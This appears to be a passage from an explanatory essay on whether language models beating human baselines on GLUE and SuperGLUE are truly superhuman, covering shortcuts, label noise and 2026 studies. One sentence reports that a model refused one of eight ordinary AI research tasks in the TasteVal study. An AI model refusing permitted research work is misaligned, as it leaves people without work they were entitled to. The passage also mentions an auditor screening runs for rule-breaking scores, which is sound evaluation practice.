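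The other six tasks came from about 30 proposals. Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve and existing systems could not, so they tested both people and BERT on the candidates and dropped those where people's lead was too small. One rejected task was a paraphrase test on which BERT scored 91.9 and people 84. The human lead on SuperGLUE at launch was therefore partly a result of this selection, and it does not measure how much better people were than machines at reading in general.

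The new rules also banned some methods that teams had used on GLUE. Systems may not use the unlabelled test questions in development, which rules out Vega's method. They may not share information between test items either, so teams can no longer merge several items into one multiple-choice question.

For the human baseline, Wang and colleagues took published scores for four tasks, including RTE. For BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC, they hired Mechanical Turk workers, paid them an average of $23.75 an hour, and followed much the same procedure as the GLUE study, with up to 30 practice examples. Workers went on to the main phase only if they completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median, a stricter filter than GLUE's 65 percent cutoff. Five workers again voted on each item, but the main phase used only 100 random test items per task, or all 146 for WSC.

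The table compares the human scores with those of the best BERT system at launch, which had extra training on related datasets, and with the version of DeBERTa that led the leaderboard in January 2021. Paired metrics are again averaged.

| Task | What the reader must do | Human | BERT, 2019 | DeBERTa, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
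| CB | Judge whether a speaker is committed to a claim | 97.35 | 87.55 | 96.65 |
| COPA | Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 100.0 | 73.8 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer to a question about a paragraph | 66.85 | 47.05 | 75.95 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name, using a news story | 91.5 | 71.65 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text entails another | 93.6 | 79.0 | 93.2 |
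| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense in two contexts | 80.0 | 69.5 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Judge whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100.0 | 64.3 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | | **89.8** | **71.5** | **90.3** |

Language models closed the initial 18.3-point gap in less than two years. T5 scored 89.3, within half a point of the human score. On 6 January 2021, Microsoft announced that a single DeBERTa model had scored 89.9 and an ensemble of several models had scored 90.3. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that a second Google system, T5 + Meena, passed the human score at about the same time. The single DeBERTa model led by 0.1 points, which is no more than the human score would change if one human answer on a 100-item task were different.

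DeBERTa's results were even more uneven than T5's on GLUE. The ensemble beat the human score on only three of the eight tasks. Its 9.1-point lead on MultiRC adds 1.1 points to its average, more than twice its overall lead. Without that task, its average would have been 0.7 points below the human average. The human score on MultiRC is one of those Wang and colleagues took from an earlier paper, and it covers only part of the test set used for the systems.

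Bowman told VentureBeat that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin, and that no successor was on the way. The best score rose one more point over the next 21 months. According to *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*, a larger Vega model led the table on 8 October 2022 with 91.3.

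## Whether a score above the human baseline is superhuman

Researchers often call a model "superhuman" on a benchmark when it beats the average accuracy of the people who took it, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes. In that sense MT-DNN was superhuman on GLUE from June 2019. It is a much bigger claim that a system scoring above 87.1 understands English better than people do. To get from the score to that claim, one has to assume four things:

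1. The people who took the test represent what people can do.
2. People and models took it under comparable conditions.
3. The model got its score by understanding the sentences.
4. A system that matches more of the gold labels is giving better answers.

Better recruits and matched conditions can take care of the first two. The others concern the test itself.

### Which people to compare with

To show what its machines could do, IBM put Deep Blue against the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and Watson against two star players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Declerck and colleagues contrast these matches with language research, where the "human baseline" is often a vague estimate that systems have to beat. Nangia and Bowman did not choose their crowdworkers for reading skill. On CoLA, T5 scored 5.2 points above the crowdworkers, but it would have scored only 0.3 points above the linguistics students,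 or 4.5 below them, depending on which published figure for the students is right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter which people AI is compared with. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The table shows how many points further the AI systems moved opinion than each group of people did.

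| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowdworkers | None | 8.2 |
| Top crowdworkers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 4.1 |

Comparing AI only with random crowdworkers would have made its advantage over people look nearly twice as large as its advantage over elite debaters, but it would still have correctly shown that AI was ahead.

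*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields and paid them to read up for 4 to 16 hours. At least two of them attempted each of eight AI research problems. People and models chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did the programming, with a limit of 40 hours on one processor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The model refused one of the eight tasks. The best of about three attempts is a far more demanding baseline than GLUE's, though it is not the best the whole profession could manage.

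One could also object that the GLUE workers were too good to stand for people in general. All nine tasks are in English, which most of the world's population cannot read. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on who took it. They propose rating each question by the share p of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

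difficulty = −log_B(p)

With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each ability. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they use a language model to extrapolate from school examinations and other tests. The scale therefore relies on the model's estimates for people who never took those tests.

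*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms, instead of comparing the system with one human score. That percentage would be much more informative than "above the human baseline", but calculating it requires individual results, and Nangia and Bowman reported only the combined answers of five workers.

### The same examples for people and models

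The models tested on GLUE had far more training examples than the human workers. In CLUES, Mukherjee and colleagues gave models and people the same 10, 20 or 30 examples. Their benchmark includes two GLUE tasks, two tasks on finding names in a text (CoNLL03 and WikiANN), and two on answering questions about a passage (SQuADv2 and ReCoRD). The table gives the highest model score on each task.

| Task | People, 10 examples | Best model, 10 examples | Best model, full training set |
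|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.8 | 88.8 | 100.0 |
| MNLI | 78.1 | 57.7 | 88.1 |
| CoNLL03 | 87.7 | 51.3 | 93.6 |
| WikiANN | 81.4 | 62.8 | 91.2 |
| SQuADv2 | 71.9 | 46.0 | 90.0 |
| ReCoRD | 94.1 | 15.7 | 80.7 |

With ten examples, people outscore the models on every task except SST-2, mostly by more than 20 points. The 51.3 on CoNLL03 appears to be what a system would get by always answering that there are no names. With full training sets, the best models outscore people on every task except ReCoRD. Mukherjee and colleagues write that fully trained models beat people on all the tasks, but this contradicts their own figures for ReCoRD.

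The extra training is not obviously unfair. If the aim is to classify Quora questions as the dataset does, studying 364,000 examples is sensible preparation. In his 2020 talk, Bowman accepted that doing well after a few examples can be sufficient evidence of understanding, but he thought that artificial limits on training would make researchers miss opportunities. The objection is stronger against the claim about understanding English, because someone who already understands English needs little more than instructions to do these tasks.

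Chatbots made it possible to test models on instructions alone. Declerck and colleagues cite early results for ChatGPT, which was given no task examples. It scored 85.2 on RTE, compared with 93.6 for people, and 58.0 on COPA, compared with 100. So in early 2023, people still regained the lead when models had no training examples.

Equal conditions are harder to define when humans and AI systems work in different ways. In the persuasion study, elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited an AI system to about the debaters' message length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. This limited comparison is the relevant one for judging whether AI argues better word for word. A political campaign, however, would have no reason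 to impose those limits, because speed is part of what makes the system useful.

### Shortcuts

A system can also score well by using shortcuts, surface patterns that predict the gold label but don't require the ability the task is meant to test. In July 2019, a month after MT-DNN passed the human score, Niven and Kao of National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan found a clear case in a test, described by Quanta Magazine, in which the reader picks the unstated assumption behind an argument. To argue that smoking causes cancer because studies link the two, for example, one has to assume that scientific studies are credible, not that they are expensive. BERT scored 77, and people without practice average 80. But choosing an option that contained "not" gave the right answer 61 percent of the time. When Niven and Kao removed such cues from the data, BERT fell to 53, about the same as guessing.

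That test is not part of GLUE, but GLUE's entailment tasks have similar problems. Declerck and colleagues cite work on several entailment datasets in which a model that never sees the first sentence does better than always giving the most common answer. The crowdworkers who wrote the examples often made contradictions by adding a negative word, so a model could guess the label from the second sentence alone.

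Tal Linzen of Johns Hopkins University and his coauthors built a test called HANS to detect another shortcut. Their paper, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), proposes that models trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This usually works, but it fails on pairs such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", or "The judge near the lawyer slept" and "The lawyer slept". BERT and three other models did far worse than chance on HANS, with close to 0 percent accuracy in most cases.

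In a rerun reported in *UNMASK* (2026), the smaller version of BERT scores 84.6 on MNLI and 52.4 on HANS overall. On the HANS items where the two sentences share their words but the first does not entail the second, it scores 9.5. Its overall HANS score is near chance because it answers "entailment" nearly every time, which is correct for about half the items.

Bowman told Quanta Magazine that no single trick would solve all of GLUE, but that many shortcuts helped and BERT could find them. He still thought BERT had "really learned something substantial about language", though not a comprehensive or robust understanding of English. The GLUE results partly support this view. BERT scored much higher than GPT, although both were fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, which contained the same shortcuts. Pretraining must have contributed something, even if part of that was a better ability to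 find shortcuts.

T5's results also suggest real but incomplete ability. Like GLUE, SuperGLUE has an unscored diagnostic set of entailment examples. For instance, "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends". In 2020 Bowman reported that T5 trailed people by 10 points on this kind of test, though it was then within half a point of them on SuperGLUE. The table of leading systems that Declerck and colleagues copied in 2023 shows the same pattern. People score 76.6 on the diagnostic set, and four of the top five systems score between 67.8 and 72.9. The other, the larger Vega model, scores −0.4, which is no better than guessing. A system that scores 96.0 on RTE can hardly be that bad at entailment, so its developers probably did not submit serious answers for the unscored diagnostic set.

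Tests like HANS have their own bias, because their builders look for items that models get wrong. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes how the writers of ANLI, another entailment test, went further by trying to fool a particular model. They kept the examples that fooled it, provided other people had confirmed the answers. A low score on such a test proves that a weakness exists, but not that it often matters in ordinary text. The weakness may also be easy to repair. Linzen and his coauthors found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the errors, which suggests that training on MNLI had done little to make the models use word order.

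Larger models needed less help on HANS. According to *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), a 530-billion-parameter model scored at chance without examples in its prompt but improved greatly with a few.

Most of the 2026 results on HANS are poor and come from small models or models with little training on the task. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters, scores 52.3 percent in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI get 39 and 45 percent of the non-entailed items right. Models trained on MNLI evidently still learn the shortcut, but these figures don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*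 (2026) concludes that models remain well behind people at inference across unfamiliar subjects. That conclusion doesn't tell us about the strongest models either, because the large language models the paper discusses there are Llama-2 and Mistral, from 2023.

### Labels and the noise ceiling

Even if a model uses no shortcuts, its score can mislead when the gold labels are debatable. Bowman's example in the 2020 talk was whether "I ate a burrito" entails "I ate a sandwich". Reasonable people disagree, but the dataset allows only one answer. He suggested that models are probably better than people at predicting the usual human answer, and asked whether this was making them look artificially good.

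Imagine a set of yes-or-no questions on which 70 percent of readers give one answer and 30 percent the other, and suppose that the gold label is always the more common answer. One reader matches it 70 percent of the time. If five readers vote independently, the chance that at least three choose the gold label is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A model that has learned only to predict the answer most people would give scores 100, 16 points higher than a vote of five people. The people might have scored nearly as well if the instructions had asked them to guess the majority's answer instead of giving their own.

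The gold label may itself come from a vote of five earlier readers, who will sometimes have settled on the less common answer. All the scores then fall:

| | Gold label is always the usual answer | Gold label is a vote of five readers |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70 | 63 |
| Majority vote of five readers | 84 | 73 |
| Model that gives the usual answer | 100 | 84 |

In the last column, 84 is the dataset's noise ceiling, the score above which a higher score no longer indicates a better system. A system that understood the questions more deeply could beat 84 only by luck or by learning the quirks of those particular voters.

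People did well on most GLUE tasks, so few items can be this contentious. If readers split 70 to 30 on one item in ten and agree on the rest, the five-person vote scores 98.4 and the model scores 100. That 1.6-point gap is still three times the margin by which MT-DNN passed the human score.

Some labels are wrong. Declerck and colleagues found a SuperGLUE passage that says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the gold label for the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". In another item, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A careful reader loses points on both items, but a model may gain them if the mistakes follow a pattern that also occurs in the training data.

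A human-level score on GLUE is weaker evidence of human-level ability than it sounds. Two people who disagree about whether a burrito is a sandwich can explain that one of them counts anything wrapped in bread as a sandwich. A system equivalent to a person would also notice this ambiguity, but GLUE gives no credit for noticing it, and a system can get full marks by guessing correctly.

Equivalence seems too strict a standard for AI in general. People and language models have very different strengths, and by the time models are better at everything they will be far ahead at most things. A few odd questions that a model gets wrong therefore seem to matter less than how reliably it does ordinary work. But this does little to justify using GLUE's human baseline as the standard. Where people score 80 because the instructions are vague, a model that also scores 80 has matched a level of reliability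 that few employers would accept.

Bowman proposed a test on which people agree at least 99 percent of the time, which would avoid spurious superhuman results. It would need 100,000 items or more because gains would be very small. He compared a rise from 98.7 to 98.9 with an earlier rise from 70 to 74, and each removes about a seventh of the remaining errors. On a 500-item sample like Nangia and Bowman's, the smaller rise would amount to one more correct answer.

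### The 2023 verdict and newer models

Declerck and colleagues concluded in 2023 that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, but that nobody could claim the opposite either, because no one had compared models and people under the right conditions. This still seems fair for GLUE and SuperGLUE. The scores they examined came from specialised, fine-tuned systems, and they excluded ChatGPT because it was still well below people on these tests.

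That conclusion no longer holds for language models in general. By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive in text conversations than world-class debaters, and Opus 5.5 chose machine-learning experiments more efficiently than specialists. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

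These results avoid much of the trouble with gold labels because they measure changes in opinion, money given and the performance of trained models. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for shortcuts by having an AI auditor check every run for scores obtained by breaking the rules. They discarded the violations they confirmed by hand. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5 or three other leading models. Each study covers a narrow skill, and neither tests reading comprehension as GLUE did. But their results are much better evidence of superhuman performance than a GLUE score of 87.6, and BERT's failures on HANS are no reason to doubt them.
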